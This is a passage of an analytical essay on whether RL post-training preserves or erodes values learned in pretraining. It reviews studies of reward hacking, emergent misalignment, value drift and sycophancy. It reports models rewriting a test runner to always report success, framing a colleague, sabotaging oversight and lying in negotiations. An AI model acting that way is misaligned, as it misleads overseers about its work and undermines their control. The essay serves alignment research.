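This is the closest available test of whether the amount and success of RL determine its effect on disposition. The two groups had the same starting model, problems, reward and algorithm, and training produced similar cheating in both. The main difference was a short addition to the prompt. If the two groups cheat equally well, their rewards are equal, so any CEG calculated from those rewards would be the same for both.

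The comparison is imperfect because models learn from their own attempts, which the prompt affects. Permission to cheat can make a model start cheating sooner. Jose and Stastny argue, from a related comparison, that starting sooner doesn't give the model more training in cheating. Their algorithm compares several answers to the same problem, so once the model cheats successfully in every answer, all the rewards are equal and it stops learning.

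The experiment also needed little training. A run had 24 steps with 4 problems each. If each problem produced 16 answers of 2,000 tokens, the run used about 3 million tokens. That is roughly 0.00005% of pretraining compute, using the operation counts from the chess experiment and again assuming 10 trillion tokens of pretraining. This is an order-of-magnitude estimate, and it doesn't apply to Anthropic's experiment. Passing a wrong test is a measure of cheating, so the scores don't show whether general programming ability changed.

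### When documents replace the prompt

Jose and Stastny then tried to give the model the same message before RL. They fine-tuned it on about 56,000 synthetic documents (roughly 200 million tokens) that presented reward hacking as a useful way for developers to find flaws. Every direct test indicated that the model had accepted the idea. It described reward hacking favourably, defended that view in debate and approved of its own cheating.

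But after the same RL, it was more misaligned than the models without the documents. It scored between 0.37 and 0.55 across four runs, while the five ordinary runs scored between 0.25 and 0.36. The ranges don't overlap, which gives a p-value of 0.008, the lowest possible with so few runs. The documents had also caused some misalignment before RL, mainly in the monitoring scenario, but the difference after RL remained when Jose and Stastny left that scenario out.

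Documents could steer the effect of RL when they introduced a new association. In another experiment, about 19,000 documents described reward hackers as people who judge actions by their consequences. After RL, the model reasoned this way about ethical questions much more often. Neither the documents nor RL alone had this effect.

Jose and Stastny suggest that pretraining had already linked reward hacking with bad character, and that the documents were too weak to break the link. They tested only one model and one environment, and a larger or better-designed set of documents might work. Even so, the result is a reason for caution about measuring a model's values by asking it questions, because predictions based on this model's stated view of reward hacking were wrong about how it would change in later training.

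### Replications with weaker effects

Golechha, Black and Bloom of the UK AI Security Institute tried to reproduce Anthropic's result with four open models from the Olmo 3 and GPT-OSS families. The models usually learned to cheat, but the misalignment was inconsistent. When the prompt described the cheats, the highest average misalignment scores were about 4% to 6%. One model that had learned the cheats from documents framed its colleague in 65% of trials, but its average misalignment score across all the tests was only 12.8%.

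Golechha and colleagues found no clear benefit from permission to cheat. In six runs with different prompts, models that had permission showed the most misalignment on two of the tests. A reader pointed out that this seemed to conflict with Anthropic's result, and Golechha and colleagues agreed that low rates and wide error bars made it hard to conclude much. The effect of the prompt on smaller models is therefore uncertain, but this doesn't undermine the clearer result on Llama.

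Yudelson and Ivanov (2026), in *Reward hacking without egregious misalignment*, trained Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS-120b on a wide range of coding tasks, let the models discover the cheats themselves, and found almost no broader misalignment. GPT-OSS-120b wrote "let's cheat" in its reasoning and replaced the program that ran the tests with one that always reported success. Both models also cheated more on some unfamiliar tasks. But their scores on Anthropic's six misalignment tests stayed near zero, except that Kimi sometimes failed the monitoring scenario both before and after training.

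Even telling the models that cheating was evil and then rewarding them for it did not make them misaligned. Fine-tuning on written examples did make both models misaligned, so they weren't immune. Yudelson and Ivanov's best guess is that the varied tasks taught a collection of tricks instead of a general character. They admit that their RL may have been too weak and that nearly all the tasks involved software.

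In a comment on their post, another researcher says that several unpublished attempts to cause misalignment through reward hacking also failed. If so, the published results make the effect look more common than it is, much as selective reporting inflates CEGs. In OpenAI's experiment, Wang and colleagues found that reward hacking on real coding tasks caused no broad misalignment on their main test, but did increase deception and sabotage of oversight.

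### Tracing values through post-training

*Value Drifts* (Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) measured how ordinary post-training changes a model's stance on contested questions, such as whether a country should stop immigration. The study tested models repeatedly during training on 550 questions, 50 on each of 11 topics.

The measurement has four steps:

1. The model answers each question five times.
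2. GPT-4o estimates the probability that each answer supports, opposes or is neutral towards the topic.
3. The researchers average these probabilities over all the answers on a topic. The three averages represent the model's value on that topic.
4. They subtract the averages at the start of a training stage from those at the end.

If v(s) is the average probability of stance s before the stage and v′(s) the average after it, the drift magnitude is

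M(s) = v′(s) − v(s)

The three probabilities add up to 1, so the three drifts add up to zero. For example, a rise of 0.38 in neutrality means support and opposition together fell by 0.38. A second measure, drift time, is the fraction of training steps that pass before a stance comes close to its highest or lowest level.

Unlike a CEG, drift has a direction, and measuring it requires neither a baseline curve nor the assumption that more of anything is better. But the measurement covers only the topics tested and can't be converted into compute.

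### Fine-tuning and preference training

Bhatia and colleagues fine-tuned four base models from the Llama 3 and Qwen 3 families, each with 3 to 8 billion parameters, on one of two public datasets. WildChat contains real conversations with a chatbot, and Alpaca contains synthetic instructions and answers.

Training on WildChat raised the 3B Llama model's neutrality on immigration by 0.38, with a drift time of 0.09, so most of the change happened in the first tenth of training. Alpaca barely affected the same model's neutrality (0.01) but raised its support by 0.15. These changes resemble the stances in the datasets, where about 72% of the relevant WildChat examples were neutral and 67% of those in Alpaca were supportive. Neither dataset's creators meant to teach a view on immigration.

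General capability did not decline on MMLU, HellaSwag or two other standard tests, although Bhatia and colleagues don't convert any change into compute. The WildChat training used 255,751 examples three times, with at most 2,048 tokens each, for a total of at most 1.6 billion tokens. If pretraining used at least 2 trillion tokens, the fine-tuning took less than 0.1% as much compute, which is again an estimate. The early drift needed only about a tenth of the fine-tuning compute.

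They then gave the fine-tuned models preference training, which uses pairs of answers with one marked as better. They compared three methods:

- PPO uses a reward model and then RL with a penalty, as InstructGPT's training did.
- DPO (direct preference optimisation) trains on the pairs without a separate reward model.
- SimPO also trains on the pairs directly, but doesn't compare the model with its earlier version.

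DPO uses the same preference formula as InstructGPT's reward model, but replaces the score r(x, y) with β log(π(y|x)/π₀(y|x)), which measures how much more likely the model has become to give an answer. Training raises this score for the better answer relative to the worse one.

The table shows the drifts after preference training on UltraFeedback, a public dataset of rated answers. Each cell gives the changes in support, neutrality and opposition, in that order.

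| Method | Abortion | Immigration | Climate action |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | +0.05, −0.05, +0.01 | +0.11, −0.10, 0.00 | +0.20, −0.18, −0.01 |
| DPO | +0.07, −0.13, +0.06 | +0.02, −0.12, +0.10 | +0.01, −0.10, +0.10 |
| SimPO | +0.11, −0.10, 0.00 | +0.18, −0.17, −0.01 | +0.27, −0.24, −0.03 |

Bhatia and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning establishes a model's values and that preference training changes them little or not at all, but their results suggest a weaker conclusion. The largest drift from preference training in the table, 0.27, is smaller than the 0.38 from fine-tuning on WildChat, but it is not minimal. On immigration, SimPO produced a drift of 0.18, more than the 0.15 from fine-tuning on Alpaca.

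The learning rate, which controls the size of each update, was also 40 times as high for fine-tuning as for PPO and SimPO. These settings are common, so the experiment reflects normal practice, but it doesn't show that fine-tuning is inherently better at changing values.

The preference data matter as well. In most of the public pairs, the preferred and rejected answers took similar stances and differed mainly in style. Bhatia and colleagues therefore made 9,453 pairs in which one answer supported a position and the other opposed it. When the supportive answer was preferred, DPO raised the 3B Llama model's support for immigration by 0.53, more than any of the fine-tuning drifts above. SimPO raised it by 0.15, and PPO did not raise it. PPO's penalty probably limited the change, since a weaker penalty allowed more drift.

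### Do the answers reveal values?

The choice of questions affects the result. Bhatia and colleagues took theirs from a collection of 8,100 prompts written by people in 75 countries, which limits their influence on the questions. But they selected the 11 topics by hand because they clearly divide opinion. A model may be unusually easy to move on such topics, or unusually likely to refuse, so the drifts can't be read as an average over all of its values.

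They answer doubts about the automatic judge, GPT-4o, more convincingly. Two of the authors checked 100 of its classifications and agreed with 92%. A second judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, gave the same label as GPT-4o in 93% of 25,000 cases.

Even a reliable stance label may not reveal the underlying value. Bhatia and colleagues infer hidden values from expressed stances, much as economists infer preferences from choices. But in a sample of neutral examples from WildChat, 62% were refusals and only 38% gave a balanced discussion, so much of the rise in neutrality may have come from learning to avoid the question.

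A model may also behave differently when it appears to be undergoing a test. Golechha and colleagues found that telling a misaligned Olmo model about an evaluation reduced its bad behaviour more than telling it to be aligned. They have little confidence in this result because the differences were small and they tested only two models.

Nor does a stance show how firmly a model holds it. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, trained base models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on survey questions to which two groups, such as Democrats and Republicans, usually give different answers. Their agreement score is the share of the model's matching answers that match the first group:

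agreement = n₁/(n₁ + n₂)

Here n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of answers that match each group's majority. A score of 0.5 means no preference. When one group's opinions made up more than half of the training data, the models favoured that group by an even larger margin on the questions covered in training. This exaggeration was smaller when the models reasoned before answering.

Liu and colleagues also tried to remove a preference. For all eleven versions of a Llama model, a second round of fine-tuning on roughly balanced data restored equal agreement. DPO on balanced data left the models close to where they had started, and some training sequences that included RL couldn't restore balance with any mixture of opinions.

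Models with the same final preference could differ in how stable that preference was. One intervention, applied while the models were in use, reversed 10% of answers in models that had started neutral and become Republican-leaning, but only 2% in models that had leaned Republican from the start. Measuring preferences only at the end of training would not reveal this difference.

### Larger models and reasoning RL

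Bhatia and colleagues tested no models larger than 8 billion parameters. Google DeepMind's *SFT drives Gemini's safety properties* offers some support for their conclusion at a much larger scale. The researchers gave the pretrained versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash only supervised fine-tuning (SFT), then compared them with the released versions, which had also been through RL and other stages.

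The two versions scored very similarly on moral dilemmas, refusals, unsafe answers and reward hacking, and they behaved similarly on 50,000 real user prompts. Google DeepMind concludes that pretraining and fine-tuning together account for most of Gemini's safety-related behaviour, but it doesn't extend the claim to other models or to future versions of Gemini.

That comparison covers only the end of training. It could miss changes that appeared during RL and later disappeared, or opposite changes that cancelled out in an average. If the fine-tuning examples included answers from models already trained with RL, both versions would show some of RL's influence.

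No study seems to have traced a model's values step by step through large-scale reasoning RL, as Bhatia and colleagues did through fine-tuning. The nearest evidence comes from OLMo 3, an open model family whose developers publish versions from each stage of post-training. Researchers have tested three dispositions in this way:

- **Harmlessness.** *Measuring the Assistant's Harmlessness Preferences on the User Turn* (2026) finds that a preference for harmless options appeared in the 32B conversational model at the DPO stage. Reasoning RL left it unchanged in one test format and increased it in another. The reasoning version of OLMo never acquired the preference.
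- **Sycophancy.** In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026), the rate at which the 7B model agreed with users to please them more than doubled after DPO. It persisted through reasoning RL.
- **Attitude to risk.** *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (2026) reports no systematic change in risky choices from either DPO or reasoning RL.

The first two results are evidence against a general rule that fine-tuning sets dispositions and preference training does not change them. The harmlessness result fits Bhatia and colleagues' explanation about data, because the conversational model's DPO training used rankings of an assistant's answers, while the reasoning model's used rankings of reasoning quality. Sycophancy is harder to explain that way, since it increased even though the preference data neither favoured nor discouraged it.

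Reasoning RL may also erase the effects of earlier training. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* describes models trained on documents about misbehaving AI systems, in a stage between pretraining and post-training. The documents made the models less aligned in similar situations, but this effect tended to disappear after reasoning training. OpenAI calls the findings early.

RL can change dispositions when the reward targets them. In *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) rewarded traits such as honesty and concern for people's well-being in realistic conversations. Only a small share of the RL data targeted these traits, yet the model improved on 44 of 53 tests, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers show small doses of beneficial trait training make AI models*. The gains extended to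 subjects the training hadn't covered, as did the damage from training on insecure code.

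## Whether the exchange rate says anything about retained values

Pretraining on human text gives a model ways of judging and acting that resemble people's. The compute figures can seem to show either that these survive reasoning RL or that they don't, so a reader could reach either conclusion without measuring the model's conduct.

### Two arguments that share a premise

The argument that humanlike values survive, or the retention argument, runs as follows:

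1. A model learns humanlike values in pretraining.
2. RL is worth little pretraining. By Ord's estimate, a 1,000,000-fold increase in RL compute improves a model only as much as a 100-fold increase in pretraining compute.
3. Training shifts a model's dispositions in proportion to the capability it adds.
4. RL therefore shifts dispositions little, and the humanlike values survive.

The opposite case, or the erosion argument, keeps the first and third premises and changes the rest:

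1. A model learns humanlike values in pretraining.
2. Reasoning RL, with a CEG of about 10, is worth many times the original pretraining.
3. Training shifts a model's dispositions in proportion to the capability it adds.
4. RL rewards results and does nothing to keep values humanlike.
5. RL therefore dominates, and the humanlike values erode.

Both are reconstructions. Nobody seems to have published either one in this form, with an exchange rate as a premise.

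In *LLMs are still mostly powered by imitative learning not RL*, Byrnes argues that even if RL took half of all training compute, it might supply only 0.01% of the information that training puts into a model. His rule of thumb is that abilities learned by imitating people come with humanlike behaviour, while abilities learned by RL come with a ruthless pursuit of reward. He thinks this fits today's models, which get only part of their abilities from RL and are ruthless only some of the time.

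That is nearly the third premise. But Byrnes also expects more RL to dilute a model's niceness, and he doesn't claim to know how fast. He calls it a bad sign that a comparatively small amount of RL already causes obvious problems. This would be surprising if dispositions changed strictly in proportion to capability.

Other writers conclude, without using any compute figures, that models retain values from pretraining. Cosmos Institute's *Alignment By Default?* describes alignment as a disposition that models inherit from their training text, and says post-training selects from what is already there. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, similarly writes in *The Adolescence of Technology* that models inherit a wide range of humanlike motivations from pretraining, and that post-training is thought to select among these more than it creates a new goal. These claims may be right, but they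 rest on a view of how training works, not on the exchange rate.

The second premises of the two arguments are compatible, because Ord's figure is a marginal rate and the CEG of 10 is a total gain. The retention argument therefore applies only to the effect of further RL. If the third premise were true, the total gain would be the relevant figure for an existing model, and it would support the argument for erosion.

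Even then, "in proportion" has no definite meaning. Suppose a model had 10^25 operations of pretraining and RL gave it a CEG of 10, so it performs like a model with 10^26 and no RL. RL accounts for 90% of the total if we count operations, but only one out of 26, or about 4%, if we count orders of magnitude. The same CEG therefore implies that RL replaced nearly all of the model's values or hardly any, depending on which we count.

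Byrnes gives an invented example of the same ambiguity. He counts "bits of selection", each of which doubles the probability of success at a task. Pretraining raises the probability from almost nothing to 0.1%, which takes 322 bits, and RL raises it from 0.1% to 90%, which takes about 10. RL accounts for only 3% of the bits, but nearly every success depends on it. Byrnes accepts both descriptions as correct. The ambiguity is harmless for capability, but anyone who wants to infer a share of retained values has to choose between the two descriptions, and the compute figures give no basis for choosing.

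### Reasons to expect some connection

It is easier to defend the weaker claim that a large gain from RL makes a change in dispositions more likely. When a gain comes from training and not from a scaffold or longer answers, something in the model must have changed. Byrnes thinks that RL mostly teaches a model when to use reasoning steps it already knows, such as backtracking or re-examining an assumption. A model that has learned to keep trying where it used to give up may also keep trying when the obstacle is a rule.

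A reader of Byrnes's essay made the related point that goals and general methods of reasoning may take up very little of the information a model learns but matter a great deal for safety, while much of the rest is facts that hardly matter, such as which pastry a particular bakery is known for. Byrnes replied that pretraining supplies goals as well. A base model may continue "I'm cold" with a plan to put on a coat, and once the model has tools, that kind of prediction can become an action. Both points seem right. Together they suggest that RL can affect goals, but they also undermine the idea that its effect is proportional, because a small change in the model could greatly change its goals.

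A more specific reason is that if a goal helps a model earn reward, training can strengthen the goal along with the skill. *OpenAI’s myopia just keeps causing alignment problems* argues that RL for capabilities can teach models to pursue reward within each training example, whatever their developers intended. Amodei criticises an older, broader version of the argument, which holds that because gaining power helps with many tasks, a model trained on enough of them might learn to seek power in general. He objects that this treats a vague argument about incentives as proof, and that people have often been wrong about how training generalises.

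Real examples are hard to interpret. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) describes a simulation in which Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had to run a business for maximum profit. It fixed prices with other sellers and lied in negotiations. Training on outcomes could produce such behaviour, but so could imitation of people in business, who have done the same things.

The link between reward and goals also depends on what the model is like when RL starts. *OpenAI's myopia* describes giving a model robust values before RL as a promising way to keep it from organising its behaviour around reward. If that works, two models could gain the same skills from the same RL but end up with different goals.

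Marks and colleagues argue that pretraining teaches a model to simulate many characters, or personas, and that post-training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. They expect this account to be less complete the more a model learns during RL. Programs that learned chess and Go by RL from a random start, with no human games, are the extreme case, and any goals they have can't come from human text.

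They therefore think that much larger post-training runs could give models goals that belong to no persona. So far they have not noticed their account predicting behaviour less well, even though post-training grew substantially during 2025, but they call this an intuitive judgement and report no measurement. The judgement also concerns only where a model's goals come from, and a model could keep a humanlike persona throughout while that persona changed from kind to cruel.

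### Dispositions that change with scale

Some dispositions change as pretraining grows, which is the best evidence that capability and disposition can be measured on the same scale at all. Larger versions of GPT-3 were less truthful on TruthfulQA. In *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations*, Perez and colleagues (2022) found that larger models were more sycophantic, meaning they more often gave the answer a user seemed to want, judging by the user's stated views.

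Size affects sycophancy, but so does preference training, which raised it sharply in OLMo 3. A trend across models that differ only in size therefore doesn't show how much of a finished model's sycophancy comes from pretraining.

Mazeika and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, asked models to choose between pairs of outcomes. Larger models were more coherent, meaning that a single ranking of the outcomes explained their choices better. A model that consistently prefers to help people and one that consistently prefers to harm them could be equally coherent, so this trend does not show whether a larger model's values are more humanlike or better.

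A later experiment by Marks and colleagues suggests that post-training can supply the content. They wrote a message in which a person says a coin flip will decide between two tasks. In one version, heads meant working out the chance of rolling a 7 with two dice, and tails meant writing a program to poison a city's water supply. The message stopped just before the result, and the model had to continue it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 continued with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Across 50 versions with different tasks, and with heads and tails swapped, it generally favoured the result that led to the task it preferred. Its base model usually gave each result a probability of about 50%.

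The two models share their pretraining, so this difference came from post-training. The test is indirect and used only tasks on which the post-trained model had strong preferences, so it doesn't show that the base model had no preferences of its own. But a post-trained model can have preferences that its base model doesn't express in the same situation, without any additional pretraining compute.

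### Equal capability with different conduct

The shared premise that gains in ability track changes in values is wrong. Scaffolds produced large gains with unchanged weights, and training on a few thousand bad answers made GPT-4o malicious without a comparable gain in ability. Llama models that learned to cheat equally well also behaved differently in other situations, depending on whether the prompt had permitted cheating.

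Marks and colleagues argue that the prompt can matter so much because each training example is evidence about what sort of character would respond that way. Someone who slips a security flaw into a customer's code may well be malicious, but someone who writes the same code because the customer asked for it is following instructions. When researchers added such a request to the prompts, training on the same insecure code no longer caused broad misalignment. What the model learns about its own character depends on what the behaviour implies, but a score records only the behaviour.

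Documents about AI can have a similar effect. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) added synthetic documents about AI systems to the pretraining text. More documents about well-behaved systems lowered a score for misaligned behaviour from 45% to 9%, and more about misaligned systems raised it. Post-training weakened these effects but did not remove them.

OpenAI's follow-up used the same kind of documents on a model about the size of o4-mini, and also tested capability. OpenAI trained one copy of the pretrained model on 230,000 documents (about 340 million tokens) in which AI systems chose well, and another on the same number of documents in which they chose badly. A third copy skipped this stage. All three then received the same reasoning training on mathematics, coding and related questions, with no safety training. They did not differ significantly on GPQA Diamond or competitive programming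 problems, so a CEG based on either test would be about the same for all three.

Their dispositions did differ on multiple-choice questions close to the documents, where the copy trained on good examples did best and the one trained on bad examples did worst. This order mostly disappeared in more realistic conversations, and the three copies did not differ significantly when OpenAI averaged the results of tests in which the model acts as an agent.

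This result doesn't fit a simple version of either argument. On most tests, differences instilled before RL didn't survive it, contrary to the retention argument. The erosion argument implies that conduct would get worse as RL continued, but it improved on every conversational test except one involving blackmail. The improvement might reflect better reasoning about which behavior would score well rather than better values, and OpenAI warns that the effects of other kinds of documents, or of more documents, might last longer. Still, reasoning RL evidently doesn't push conduct in one fixed direction.

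A model's dispositions may not change together. *Four LLM loss functions four flavors of LLM misalignment* traces pride, jealousy and trolling to pretraining and supervised fine-tuning, and other kinds of misbehaviour to other stages. A model could become less jealous and more prone to cheating over the same period of training, and a single percentage for "values retained" would average the two changes.

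### What more pretraining would have produced

There is a further problem with both arguments, and it would remain even if RL had a precisely known CEG. The calculation involves three models:

- B is the base model.
- P is the same model after post-training.
- H is a hypothetical plain model with enough extra pretraining to score as well as P.

The compute-equivalent gain matches the post-trained model P with the hypothetical model H on a single score. Whether values survived post-training depends on how P's dispositions compare with those of the base model B. H can't be used to judge this, because nobody has trained it or knows what its dispositions would be.

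Davidson and colleagues point out that extra pretraining usually improves a wide range of abilities, whereas many post-training enhancements are specific to one domain. H would therefore differ from P in what it can do outside the test. It would probably differ from B in its dispositions as well as its skill. If it resembled the larger GPT-3 models, for example, it would repeat more popular misconceptions than B does.

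The choice of text also matters, because two versions of H could reach the same score on different text and have different values. The documents in *Alignment Pretraining* changed models' conduct considerably, and a developer who needed ten times as much pretraining compute would probably need new text too. Recent web pages contain a lot of writing about chatbots, which Marks and colleagues report appears to influence the personas of current assistants.

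So "RL is worth ten times the pretraining" doesn't mean that RL influenced the model's values ten times as much as pretraining did. Nor does a low exchange rate mean that pretraining's influence survived. More pretraining would also have changed the values B started with, possibly by more than RL did.

### If RL only draws out existing abilities

A defender of the retention argument could drop the exchange rate and rely instead on the disputed claim that RL mostly draws out abilities a model already has. They would then argue that if RL adds nothing new, the values from pretraining must still be there.

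LIMA, a 2023 paper on fine-tuning, proposed that a model learns almost all its knowledge and capabilities in pretraining, and that alignment training teaches it which style or format to use with people. Interconnects' *Elicitation, the simplest way to understand post-training* also describes post-training as extracting and amplifying useful behaviour in the base model. It compares this to a Formula 1 team that makes its car much faster over a season through aerodynamics and other changes, while keeping the same chassis and engine. Better post-training raised one open model's average score from 35 to 48 with mostly the same base. But Interconnects rejects the word "superficial" for this kind of change, because it affects what the model does as well as its style.

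The reply fails because making an existing behaviour more frequent may add no capability, but it is exactly what changes a disposition.

Suppose a base model lies in 1% of conversations and training raises this to 90%. Over 500 conversations, the base model would almost certainly have lied at least once (1 − 0.99^500 ≈ 99%). By the standard researchers apply to mathematics problems, the training drew out something the model could already do, even though the model lost most of its honesty.

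Emergent misalignment is a real case of this kind. If Wang and colleagues are right, fine-tuning strengthened a malicious character that the model had already learned in pretraining. Amodei, who favours the selection view, likewise argues that a model might seek power simply because it has taken on the personality of a villain from fiction.

Selecting between characters can also produce behavior that doesn't belong to any one of them. Marks and colleagues imagine a model that can play Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge ends in 2020. A developer trains it to answer knowledgeably but to deny knowing anything about the 2024 Olympics. The model might learn to play a lying Alice, or it might learn to switch to Bob whenever the Olympics come up. Bob doesn't know the answer, so neither character lies, but the user is still misled. The second solution adds a rule for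 choosing between the two characters without adding a new character or new knowledge.

Evidence from inside models doesn't support the reply either. Features found in a base model usually still represent similar concepts after post-training, and in one setting fewer than 1% of features were specific to the post-trained model. This shows that a model keeps its concepts. But a model needs a concept of deception both to deceive people and to avoid deceiving them, so keeping the concept doesn't show which it is disposed to do.

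The reply still supports a claim about what kind of values a model will have. If post-training mostly selects from what pretraining supplied, those values will probably be recognisably human, even when they are bad. Byrnes gives the example of Microsoft's 2023 Bing chatbot, Sydney, which he believes was trained without RL. It behaved very badly, but in a human way. The claim helps predict how a model might go wrong, but it gives no assurance that the model has kept the values its developers would want, or even those most common in its training text.

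### A disposition-equivalent gain

One could try to repair both arguments by measuring dispositions on the same scale as capabilities. The disposition-equivalent gain (DEG) of a post-training method would be the factor by which pretraining compute would have to grow to shift a given disposition v as far as the method does. It is calculated like the CEG, but with a measure of v, such as the share of answers that are truthful or sycophantic, in place of the test score.

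If v changes by m points for each tenfold increase in pretraining compute, and post-training changes it by s points, then

DEG = 10^(s/m)

The DEG exists only if plain models show a steady trend with scale and post-training moves the disposition in the same direction. If m is close to zero, the DEG is as meaningless as a CEG with a flat baseline. If s and m have opposite signs, more pretraining moves the disposition in the opposite direction from post-training, so no increase in compute will match the shift. The test, the prompt and the mixture of pretraining text must also stay the same, since each can change a disposition even when compute doesn't change.

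With this definition, the shared premise becomes a testable claim:

log₁₀ DEG = k × log₁₀ CEG

Here k has to be the same positive number for every disposition, capability test and training method. Otherwise, knowing the CEG wouldn't be enough to work out the DEG.

The TruthfulQA scores that Ouyang and colleagues reported for GPT-3 and InstructGPT provide a rough worked example. The models were prompted with an instruction to avoid myths, with sample answers, or with both. The table gives the percentage of true answers. The fourth column is the slope m of the line through the two GPT-3 scores, and the fifth is the shift s from the 175B GPT-3 to the 175B InstructGPT.

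| Prompt | GPT-3 1.3B | GPT-3 175B | Change per tenfold compute (m) | Shift from post-training (s) | DEG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction | 34.0 | 57.0 | +10.8 | +24.5 | about 190 |
| Instruction and samples | 33.5 | 43.8 | +4.8 | +17.2 | about 3,600 |
| Samples | 31.2 | 28.4 | −1.3 | +42.8 | none |

In the top row, scale and post-training both made the model more truthful. InstructGPT's training increased truthfulness as much as about 190 times more pretraining would have, if the trend line holds that far beyond GPT-3. The bottom row has the largest shift in points of the three, but it has no DEG because plain models became slightly less truthful with size.

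The middle row shows how fragile the figures are. Its shift is smaller than the top row's, but its DEG is about 19 times as large because the slope is shallower. The DEG would have been about 950 if the 1.3B model had scored 2 points lower, and about 26,000 if it had scored 2 points higher. Two models are also too few to establish a steady trend, and the measure mixes disposition with knowledge.

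Even if we accept the DEG of 190, the value of k depends heavily on which test is used to calculate the CEG. The 175B scores on HellaSwag give InstructGPT a CEG of about 1.7, which makes k roughly 10. The test of positive and negative opinions gives a CEG of only 1.03 and a k of about 160. French translation, where InstructGPT did worse than GPT-3, gives a k of about −2. All three values come from the same two models, so no single k would let a reader predict the change in truthfulness from the change in capability.

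Better data could remove some of the noise. Researchers would need base models of many sizes, pretrained on the same mixture of text, and would need to ask each the same questions before and after post-training. A reliable DEG might then be a useful warning. For example, a DEG of 100 for sycophancy would mean that a developer's post-training had made the model as sycophantic as 100 times as much pretraining compute would have.

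The shift s, however, is already enough to answer the question of retained values. Like the drift that Bhatia and colleagues measured, it can be measured without a baseline curve. Converting s into compute reintroduces H, the model that nobody has trained. H matches the real model on a single disposition, and all its other dispositions are unknown.
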